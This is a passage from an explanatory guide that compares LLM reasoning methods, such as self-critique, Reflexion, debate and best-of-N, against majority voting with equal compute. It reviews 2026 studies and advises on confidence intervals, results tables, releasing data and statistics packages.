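In July 2026, Mirzaei repeated the comparison with confidence intervals, using 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500 and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Mirzaei tested all seven methods on the two smaller models and four on the largest, for 36 comparisons across the two benchmarks. The next table shows each method's accuracy minus that of a majority vote with the same number of generated tokens, in percentage points. A dagger marks a difference that is significant after Holm correction within one combination of model and benchmark.

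| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain, temperature 0 | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan-and-solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | not run | not run |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | not run | not run |
| Reflexion, forced to retry | −5.0 | −9.0 † | −5.3 † | −4.2 | −5.5 † | −10.1 † |
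| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7 † | −5.1 | −3.6 † | −6.3 † |
| Best-of-N, model chooses | −7.7 † | −8.1 † | −4.9 | −14.1 † | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Multi-agent debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | not run | not run |

No method was significantly better than the vote, and ten results were significantly worse. All ten came from methods in which the model criticises its answers, reflects on them or chooses between them. Two of these ten results stayed significant after Mirzaei corrected for all 36 comparisons. They must be best-of-N with the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 (interval −20.0 to −8.4) and forced Reflexion with the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 (−15.0 to −5.7), because no other p-value is small enough.

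Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and best-of-N scored below the vote in all 18 of their comparisons. This consistency is stronger evidence than any one result, but weaker than 18 independent experiments would be, because the comparisons share questions and baseline chains. Mirzaei also chose this grouping after correcting a scoring error in best-of-N. The grouping fixed in advance was Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and debate, which all make repeated passes over earlier answers, and they lost all 16 of their comparisons. Treating each combination of model and benchmark as one observation gives a p-value of 0.016, which is still a little too small because all three models answered the same questions.

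The 26 non-significant differences don't show that the methods perform the same as voting. For example, the interval for debate with the 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K runs from −6.5 to +1.7.

Reflexion's two positive results came from the smallest model, which never retried, so they are not evidence that reflection helps. Mirzaei therefore added a forced version that always reflects and retries three times, which tests the idea of reflection rather than the published method.

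The claim that no method won also depends on counting replies that hit the length limit as wrong, as Mirzaei does. On the 109 MATH-500 questions where every method gave a readable answer, best-of-N with the largest model beat the vote by 2.7 points (p = 0.024) instead of losing by 2.4. Plan-and-solve was already ahead with the 3-billion-parameter model, and its lead became significant in a similar subset. These subsets leave out the longer and harder questions, so the two wins are only suggestive.

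### Choosing an answer or counting votes

Best-of-N allows a cleaner test, because a program can count votes over the same eight solutions that the model chooses from. Any difference in accuracy then comes only from how the final answer is chosen.

| Model | Benchmark | Model chooses | Majority vote | Difference (95% interval) | Questions with different picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 (−13.3 to −3.3) | 30 |
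| 1.5B | MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 (−17.3 to −6.0) | 55 |
| 3B | GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 (−10.7 to −0.7) | 17 |
| 3B | MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 (−24.0 to −11.3) | 48 |
| 7B | GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 (−5.3 to +0.7) | 8 |
| 7B | MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 (−4.7 to +2.0) | 24 |

Counting was significantly better with the two smaller models. With the largest, 150 questions are too few to tell the two procedures apart. Mirzaei attributes the narrower gap to the largest model usually picking the same answer as the majority. When the two picks differed and exactly one was right, the model's pick was right on one of five GSM8K questions (20%) and two of six MATH-500 questions (33%), which is far too few to tell whether larger models are better judges.

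Some of the loss may come from Mirzaei's prompt. The smallest model picked the first solution about three quarters of the time, whatever its quality, and Mirzaei didn't test a prompt that scores each solution separately. Mirzaei also cites earlier work in which a model with about 7 billion parameters beat majority voting after being trained as a judge, so the result applies to models that judge their own solutions without such training.

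### Debate against voting

In September 2026, Ferreira and colleagues compared debate and voting with 23 open models, from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Three copies of each model debated for three rounds, and the control was a vote over nine independent chains. Each task had 100 questions. The table shows accuracy averaged over the models.

| Task | Single answer | Debate | Vote over nine chains |
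|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on the last three tasks, but voting gained about as much or more. The only significant difference between debate and voting was voting's 2.3-point lead on CommonsenseQA (p = 0.011). The two methods generated roughly the same number of tokens, and counting total tokens would make the comparison worse for debate.

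During the debates, copies of the model changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. Nine fresh chains achieved the same improvement without any exchange.

Ferreira and colleagues tested debate among participants that differ, where many researchers expect it to work better. They formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine answers from the same three models. Debate was 1.04 points less accurate, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.61. They computed this interval by resampling teams, which had all answered the same questions, so it leaves out the uncertainty from which questions were drawn. Better reassurance comes from a second draw of questions, on which debate was 0.93 points less accurate.

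Debate significantly beat the vote in one case, by 2.8 points on MMLU, for teams of four models with a second copy of the weakest. With five kinds of team and four tasks, one significant win could easily be a false positive. Giving the copies different personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, lowered debate's score by 2 to 4 points in most of the tests on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, studied debate under a stricter kind of budget. They gave each copy one fixed window of tokens for both reading and writing. If the window is W tokens, the question takes q, fixed instructions take c and each message from another copy takes m, then a copy in a group of n has this many tokens left for its own reasoning:

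W − q − c − (n − 1) × m

Suppose the window is 1,200 tokens, the question and instructions take 200 and each message takes 200. A chain in a majority vote can then use 1,000 tokens, but each of five debaters has only 200, which is too few for many word problems.

Nguyen and colleagues tested five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on four benchmarks, varying the window and the number of copies. Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings. In paired tests, self-consistency was significantly better in 57% of the settings and debate in 0.5%, or about five. If the two methods were always equally accurate, debate would get about 25 significant wins by chance.

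The 980 settings come from only 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and the percentages depend on which context window sizes the researchers included. With 1,200 tokens, self-consistency led by 42 points, or by 13.7 after excluding settings in which the debaters had only the minimum room to write. By 6,000 tokens the lead was below 1 point. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, it stayed indistinguishable from zero up to 32,000 tokens. The design deliberately handicaps debate, because debaters that read more have less room to reason, which isn't the case with a large context window. The 93% is therefore most relevant to systems with tight limits on context. With larger windows, the study suggests that both methods are about equally accurate, so the extra reading in debate has no measurable benefit.

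Bertalanič and Fortuna (May 2026) tested whether copies of a model in a debate gain anything from each other's arguments. Ten copies either debated for three rounds, revised their own answers alone, or revised them after reading reasoning about unrelated problems. Each condition ended in a vote. MMLU-Hard is a selection of difficult MMLU subjects, such as college physics and formal logic.

| Benchmark and model | One answer | Debate | Revision alone | Unrelated reasoning |
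|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Revision alone beat debate in all six rows, even though debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many total tokens, which strengthens the result. The comparison also shows that a single answer can be a misleading baseline. With Qwen on GSM-Hard, debate more than doubled the accuracy of one answer, but the copies did slightly better when they never saw one another's work.

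The statistics are less reliable. Qwen answered 1,017 questions on GSM-Hard, but every other row has 100 questions with three runs each. The published margins are calculated as if these were 300 independent questions. For Qwen's debate on MMLU-Hard, the published margin is ±5.5 points, but it could be as wide as ±9.6 if calculated for 100 questions. The p-values may be too small for the same reason.

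The limit of 350 tokens per reply may also explain Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard. Its ten debaters generated 3,384 tokens per problem. If this count covers only the last round, as the matching input counts suggest, their replies averaged 338 tokens, and the limit would have cut many of them off before the final answer.

Fixed limits also make it harder to interpret a small test from May 2026 in which debate did best. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, let each method generate at most 960 tokens per question. A single chain could use all 960, a vote had three chains of up to 320 tokens each, and a debate between two copies of the model had seven short turns.

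| Benchmark and model | Single chain | Vote over three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| MuSiQue, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| GSM8K, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

With Llama on 300 MuSiQue questions, debate beat the vote: only debate got 47 of the questions right, and only the vote got 37 others right. The exact McNemar p-value is about 0.33, and the Bonett-Price interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to +9.3 points. Hu and colleagues also warn that debate used much more of its allowance on MuSiQue than the vote did. On GSM8K, debate's opening turns had a limit of 192 tokens, well below the roughly 300 that Mirzaei's models needed for one solution. The 320-token limit may likewise have hurt Ministral's vote, though Hu and colleagues suspect the temperature was the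 cause.

### One model or several with the same reasoning limit

Tran and Kiela (April 2026) tested whether dividing the work among several calls helps when every system has the same limit on reasoning tokens. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came from MuSiQue and FRAMES, which both require combining several facts. The table shows accuracy averaged over the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

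| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single model | Sequence of steps | Parallel roles | Debate | Several answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

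The single model led at every limit above 100 tokens. Tran and Kiela say no system could reason usefully at 100. The single model's lead over debate shrank from 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.6 at 10,000. The strongest evidence is the paired comparison with the sequence of steps at 1,000 tokens, where the single model led by 4.4 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.1 with Qwen.

The averages do not show that results differed between models. On MuSiQue, the single model beat debate by 5.7 points at the highest limit with the DeepSeek model, but debate won at all six limits with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, by 3.0 to 5.1 points. Since the limits were only upper bounds, debate may have won by reasoning for longer. Telling the single model to think more before answering raised its accuracy at each limit and brought it level with debate at 2,000 tokens, although debate stayed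 ahead at the other five.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single model to do well. In a multi-agent system, later calls may receive only messages written from the original material. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, these messages can't contain more information about the correct answer than the material does. An ideal reader with the original material would therefore do at least as well as one with only the messages.

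The argument is weaker for real models, because they don't use all the information they are given. Like messages between calls, a chain of thought adds no information to the question, yet it raises accuracy by making the answer easier to work out. Messages could help in the same way, and only experiments can show whether they do.

### Where more elaborate methods came out ahead

Tran and Kiela expected a sequence of steps to help when a single model has trouble using its context. They tested this by damaging the text given to Qwen3-30B-A3B on MuSiQue, with a limit of 1,000 reasoning tokens. When they replaced 30% of the text's tokens with random ones, the single model was still ahead. At 50% the gap narrowed, and at 70% the sequence was clearly better. Masking tokens produced a similar reversal, but deleting them did not. When the researchers added irrelevant sentences, the single model stayed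 ahead throughout.

This is a plausible advantage for a method that filters information in stages. But the evidence comes from one model at one limit, and Tran and Kiela describe the reversal without confidence intervals. Randomly replacing 70% of a text is also far more disruptive than the clutter in most real documents.

*What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) reports a much larger win for Reflexion. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered questions by alternating between reasoning and calls to tools such as search. The experiments used 500 questions from HotPotQA, 500 from FEVER, which tests whether evidence supports a claim, and 1,015 from GSM8K. Simhadri ran each experiment three times. The table gives accuracy, with total tokens per question in parentheses.

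| Method | HotPotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 38.3% (9,162) | 62.2% (3,508) | 75.7% (3,720) |
| Single run, then one revision | 39.2% (12,399) | 63.7% (5,996) | 85.9% (4,752) |
| Vote over three runs | 44.4% (27,846) | 63.3% (10,752) | 79.2% (11,434) |
| Three runs, combined by the model | 42.8% (35,398) | 66.7% (15,037) | 87.7% (13,945) |
| Reflexion, up to seven attempts | 46.0% (46,567) | 78.4% (18,715) | 84.7% (5,676) |

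Reflexion's lead on the first two benchmarks was unfair, as Simhadri acknowledges, because the program checked each attempt against the correct answer and stopped as soon as one was right. On FEVER, which has only three possible labels, someone allowed up to seven random guesses under the same rule would score 94%.

The costs don't match either, because Reflexion used about as many tokens on HotPotQA and FEVER as five independent runs would have, and the largest vote had only three. The results come with standard deviations over three runs but no confidence intervals. On HotPotQA, Reflexion's 1.6-point lead over the vote is smaller than the vote's standard deviation of 3.8 points.

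The single revision on GSM8K is better evidence for self-correction. It didn't use the correct answers, and it beat the vote by 6.7 points with less than half the tokens. A gap of that size on 1,015 questions is unlikely to be due to chance.

Gemini's lower starting accuracy may explain why this seems to contradict Mirzaei's results. Its single run scored only 75.7%, while Mirzaei's 3-billion-parameter model scored 84% on GSM8K questions without tools. Many of Gemini's errors may therefore have come from the tool-using format rather than the mathematics. A second call could repair such errors with little extra compute, whereas a vote helps only if most runs avoid them.

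Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *When Debate Helps* that ordinary debate was more accurate on average than a vote over 20 chains, with budgets they describe as matched. Over eight sets of questions, debate among four copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8%, against 71.6% for the vote. With OLMo-3-7B, debate averaged 60.1% and the vote 58.2%.

Most of the difference with Qwen comes from moral reasoning, where debate got 30 of 60 questions right and voting got 18. Without that subject, debate's average lead falls from 3.2 points to 0.8. With OLMo, debate scored higher than voting on four of the eight sets, and its largest gain was six questions out of 60, in accounting. Zhao and colleagues give confidence intervals for improved versions of debate compared with ordinary debate, but not for debate compared with voting. Those intervals cover only variation between runs.

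Their explanation of when debate can help is more useful than the averages. They split debate's gain over a vote on the copies' first answers into three parts:

gain = (share of questions where the vote is wrong but some copy is right) × (share of these that debate rescues) + (share where every copy is wrong) × (share of these that debate solves anyway) − (share where the vote is right) × (share of these that debate spoils)

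Suppose the vote is right on 75% of questions, and on another 10% the vote is wrong but at least one copy is right. If debate corrects 40% of the second group and makes 4% of the first group wrong, it gains 4 points and loses 3. Because the vote is usually right, a low rate of new errors can cancel most of the gain from a high rate of corrections.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether models respond to the quality of an argument. Using saved debates in which the copies had proposed both right and wrong answers, they showed a copy another copy's reasoning with the stated answer removed. Correct reasoning moved it further towards the right answer than wrong reasoning of the same length, for both models and both benchmarks they tried. Debaters can therefore use information that is not counted in a vote. In a separate control, a final judging step was about 2 points more accurate after two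 or three rounds of debate than when applied to the first answers. Those rounds required extra calls, so the control shows that discussion can help, but not that it works better than using the same compute for more chains.

### Stronger models and other tasks

The most capable model in these comparisons is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, and most of the others are much smaller. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because stronger ones get nearly everything right on standard benchmarks, which leaves little for debate to improve. A test of current frontier models would need harder questions.

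Tran and Kiela also ran several versions of Gemini on MuSiQue without a limit on reasoning. From Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, stronger versions did better both alone and in a sequence of steps, and the model alone usually stayed slightly ahead of the sequence. This suggests that the sequence doesn't become more useful as models improve. But the costs were unequal, and the test didn't include debate, which had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro alone on the same benchmark.

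*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tests newer models. A scaffold is the program that manages a model's calls and tools, and GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require tools such as web search. On its easiest level, the accuracy gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds was 4 points for GPT-5, 6 for Gemini, 13 for Claude Opus and 23 for the smaller Claude Haiku. These gaps are not adjusted for cost. The best score minus the worst is also never negative, so chance alone would produce some gap even if the scaffolds were equally good. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) varies the compute given to six frontier models but uses the same scaffold for all of them, so it can't show which method uses compute best.

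Either outcome is plausible with frontier reasoning models. They already check and revise their work within a single chain, so a separate critique may have less left to correct. Ferreira and colleagues found that the most effective combination in their experiments was long reasoning followed by a vote. But a stronger model may also be a better judge of its own answers. A team can check this by looking only at questions where the model's choice differs from the majority answer and exactly one of the two is right. Letting the model choose is more accurate than taking a majority vote if the model is right on more than half of these questions.

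Mirzaei's results are only weak evidence about self-criticism on essays, because mathematics is well suited to voting. Programming is different because running the code gives the model new information about its mistakes. A method that uses test results needs a baseline with equal compute that can use them too, for example by generating several programs and keeping one that passes.

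## Writing up the comparison

Few papers report how uncertain their comparisons are. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024, and reports that "16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results", the figure Arawjo cites. The figure is approximate, because reviewers who assessed the same articles agreed only moderately, and it leaves out papers that test prompting methods on existing benchmarks.

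A smaller review of AI hiring tools, *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), found that 21 of 28 results had no measure of variability. *FlyAOC* (2026), which tests AI agents on fruit-fly genetics, lists five influential agent benchmarks that give scores without confidence intervals and attributes this to the expense of running agents. Expense is a good reason not to repeat a run, but a confidence interval over questions needs no new runs. FlyAOC's own intervals come from resampling saved results.

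### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft's practices as preliminary. According to Arawjo, the draft calls for evaluators to quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and endorses its sections on releasing transcripts and qualifying claims.

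The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, proposes reporting confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right and has an interval of 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson interval. The institute then compares this model with one that gets 87 right, and suggests that if their intervals overlap, there may be no reason to think either is better.

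The difference between these scores is not significant, but the overlap between their confidence intervals doesn't establish that. If both models answered the same questions, even the most favourable split, in which one model alone was right on four questions and the other on none, has an exact p-value of 0.125. With scores of 83 and 90, the intervals would still overlap, but a paired test would be significant if there was at most one question that only the lower-scoring model got right.

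*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. It covers planning but not the interpretation of results. It recommends a power analysis to check whether there are enough questions. It also recommends that evaluators who tune a prompt document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Such a log would show the unsuccessful versions that papers on prompting usually omit.

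The Canadian post's reporting guidance covers the model version, settings and prompts, but not the tokens each method used. A team could follow it fully and still compare critique-and-revise only with a single chain that produced a fifth as much text.

### The results table

Each row below is a column that a published results table should have. The figures come from the invented example.

| Column | Single chain | Critique-and-revise | Vote over five chains |
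|---|---|---|---|
| Right out of 50 | 32 | 39 | 38 |
| 95% interval (Wilson) | 50.1% to 75.9% | 64.8% to 87.2% | 62.6% to 85.7% |
| Runs per question | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Generated tokens per question, mean | 300 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Generated tokens, 10th to 90th percentile | needs measurement | needs measurement | needs measurement |
| Total tokens per question, mean and percentiles | needs measurement | needs measurement | needs measurement |
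| Difference from the equal-cost baseline (95% Bonett-Price interval) | one chain is its own baseline | +2 points (−10.6 to +14.4) | baseline |
| Adjusted p-value (exact McNemar, Holm) | none | 1.0 | none |

The first column gives a count because readers can use it directly in any formula. A five-chain vote counts as one run, since it returns one answer. The mean number of tokens determines the bill, while the percentiles show whether a few very long replies account for much of it.

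The table has to name the unit in which the costs are equal, here generated tokens.

The 14-point gain over the single chain (+1.5 to +25.4) took five times the generated tokens, so it belongs on a separate line labelled as unequal in compute. The 8-to-1 split gives a p-value of 0.039 if this was the only planned comparison, or 0.117 if the team tested all three pairs.

A note under the table should state what the intervals cover. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) has a good note that gives the interval method for each measure and explains that the intervals reflect variation between test questions, but not errors by the AI judge or differences between training runs. The researchers also disclose that they raised the number of bootstrap resamples from 2,000 to 10,000 for some results because the intervals had depended on the random seed. In the invented example, the note would say that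 each method used one prompt wording, so the intervals leave out variation between wordings.

### Wording the claim

The next table pairs overclaims with supported statements of the same results. The first case uses Mirzaei's comparison of voting with letting the model choose, and the second and third use the invented example.

| Case | Overclaimed | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Clear win at equal cost | "Majority voting is better than letting a model choose its best answer." | "With Qwen2.5-3B on 150 MATH-500 problems, a majority vote over eight solutions was 17.3 points more accurate than the model's choice among the same eight (95% interval 11.3 to 24.0), and used no more tokens." |
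| Win only over a cheaper baseline | "Self-critique improves reasoning, raising accuracy from 64% to 78%." | "Critique-and-revise was 14 points more accurate than a single chain (1.5 to 25.4) but generated five times as many tokens. It got 39 questions right, and a vote that generated as many tokens got 38." |
| Interval that includes zero | "Critique-and-revise outperforms voting", or "Critique-and-revise matches voting." | "Critique-and-revise got one more question right than a vote with the same number of generated tokens. The interval on the difference (−10.6 to +14.4 points) is too wide to show which is more accurate, or that they are equivalent." |
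| Top scorer among many | "Prompts with worked examples are best for sorting support tickets." | "Two of eight prompts tied for the highest score, with 13 of 20 tickets right. No two prompts differed significantly after correction for all 28 comparisons." |

Even a clear win supports a claim only about the model, kind of question and budget that the team tested. With Mirzaei's largest model, for example, voting and choosing did not differ significantly.

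The fourth case comes from Arawjo's demonstration, which tested eight prompts on 120 support tickets and then drew smaller random sets of those tickets. The top scorer on 20 tickets was an inferior prompt 43% of the time. Arawjo's corrected intervals ruled out the worst prompt in 3% of the draws of 20 tickets and 97% of the draws of 80. The supported wording can therefore include the number of questions a follow-up would need, which is more useful than reporting only that the result was not significant.

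The evalci package from Chandrahas prints the difference, its interval, the p-value and the number of questions in one line, but the author still has to add the token counts to the write-up.

### What to release

The most useful file is a plain table with one row per question, method and run. For 50 questions, three methods and one run, it has 150 rows. Each row should give a question identifier, whether the answer was right, the input and generated tokens, and whether the reply hit a limit. If questions share a passage or template, it should also give the group. Other researchers also need:

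- the raw generations, including intermediate drafts, critiques and the separate chains in a vote
- every prompt, including versions the team tried and dropped
- the grading code and answer key, or the AI judge's exact version and prompt
- the random seeds, temperature, token limits, software and hardware
- the exact model version and the dates of the runs, since a company can change or withdraw a model

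The per-question outcomes matter most because nearly every other analysis depends on them. With them, a reader can run a paired test, allow for grouped questions, choose another correction for multiple comparisons or drop questions with faulty answer keys. Accuracies alone don't allow any of this, and rerunning the experiment may be impossible if the model is no longer available. For example, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* resampled the items for most results on one test, but had to use Wilson intervals for two results that lacked item-level outputs.

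If the team ran each method several times, it should publish the results of every run instead of only the averages. The Princeton researchers point out that these results show whether a model fails on the same tasks every time, and that a developer can work on those tasks if it does.

With the raw generations, other researchers can correct the grading and look for problems that accuracy doesn't measure. When the Princeton team analysed transcripts from a customer-service benchmark, the most common violation they found was an incorrect charge or refund. In a comparison of prompting methods, readers can also use the separate chains to take votes over a different number of chains, which gives them a baseline that uses a different amount of compute.

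Researchers should document an AI grader more thoroughly than an answer key. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, six models graded 860 student essays on four topics, and their average grades agreed substantially with human ones. The AI grades differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but trained raters' grades for the same essays did not (p = 0.47). Arawjo then used human grades for 30 random essays per topic to estimate and correct the models' errors, and the p-value rose to 0.31. A team that uses an AI grader should therefore have people grade a random sample, use those grades to correct the comparison, and release the human grades.

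One drawback of full release is that developers may train later models on the questions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes withholding part of each test set. A team can still publish outcomes under anonymous question identifiers and share the questions and raw generations only with researchers who agree to keep them private. The published outcomes are enough for every test in the results table.

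### Software

Several free packages do these calculations, but their methods differ.

| Package | For one accuracy | For two methods on the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| bayes_evals | Beta interval with a uniform prior | Bayesian interval, with the probability that one method is better |
| evalci | Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval | permutation, bootstrap or McNemar test, each with a bootstrap interval |
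| evalstats | Wilson interval | Bonett-Price interval and mid-p McNemar test |
| Inspect | standard error from the central limit theorem | no paired test by default |

Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is mainly a program for running evaluations. Its logs keep the question-level scores that the other packages need. The standard error Inspect computes is fine for large benchmarks, but on small ones it has the same weaknesses as the Wald interval.

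The first three packages give almost the same interval for a single accuracy that isn't close to 0% or 100%. They differ more on paired results. The permutation test in evalci randomly swaps the two methods' results on each question, which for right-or-wrong scores simulates the exact McNemar test. Because evalstats uses the mid-p version, the two packages can disagree on whether a borderline result, such as a 7-to-1 split, is significant.

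The intervals for the 8-to-1 split also differ. A percentile bootstrap gives about +4 to +26 points, while Bonett-Price gives +1.5 to +25.4. The bootstrap's higher lower limit makes the gain look more certain than it is. Chandrahas checked evalci's code against reference implementations. The check shows that the code computes these methods correctly, but not that every method suits a benchmark of 50 questions.

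When comparing many methods, evalci applies Holm's correction or the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure across all pairs of methods. Benjamini-Hochberg is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, rather than the chance of any false positive. The evalstats package widens its confidence intervals with the Šidák correction and adjusts p-values with Shaffer's procedure or the Romano-Wolf procedure.

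Only evalstats has a documented way to combine accuracy with resource use. The user supplies a second measure, such as tokens, and the program labels each method by whether another is more accurate and uses fewer resources, or marks the comparison as ambiguous. The labels are based on bootstrapping, so they deserve some caution on a small benchmark. The team still has to run the equal-compute vote and include it in the data, because the program can't supply a missing baseline.

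For 50 right-or-wrong answers, the defaults in evalstats most closely match the methods that did well in simulations. Teams should report the package they used, its version and the interval method, because "95% confidence interval" could refer to any of the methods in the table.

### When a paper gives only accuracies and the number of questions

A reader can check a reported accuracy by converting it to a count. On 50 questions, 76% is 38 correct answers and 78% is 39, so a single run can't score 77%. A reported 77% probably comes from averaging several runs or leaving out some questions, and the paper should state which.

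Readers can use the counts to compute a Wilson interval for each method and an unpaired interval for the difference. The counts can also show that a difference is not significant. If each method answered the same questions once, a gap of five or fewer correct answers is never significant at the 5% level by the two-sided exact McNemar test, however large the benchmark, because even a 5-to-0 split gives p = 0.0625.

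The MMLU reanalysis by Chandrahas used only total scores. For each model, it generated an artificial list of right and wrong answers that matched the model's accuracy, then compared the lists with unpaired tests. Three of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Chandrahas calls this count an upper bound, because a paired test would be more powerful if the models tended to get the same questions wrong. The original table also didn't show whether all the scores came from the same test setup, and no reanalysis of the totals could correct for differences in setup.

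Token use is harder to reconstruct. A description of the method may give the number of calls but not the length of the replies or how often optional steps ran, so a reader can't work out how many chains a vote would need to match the method's compute.
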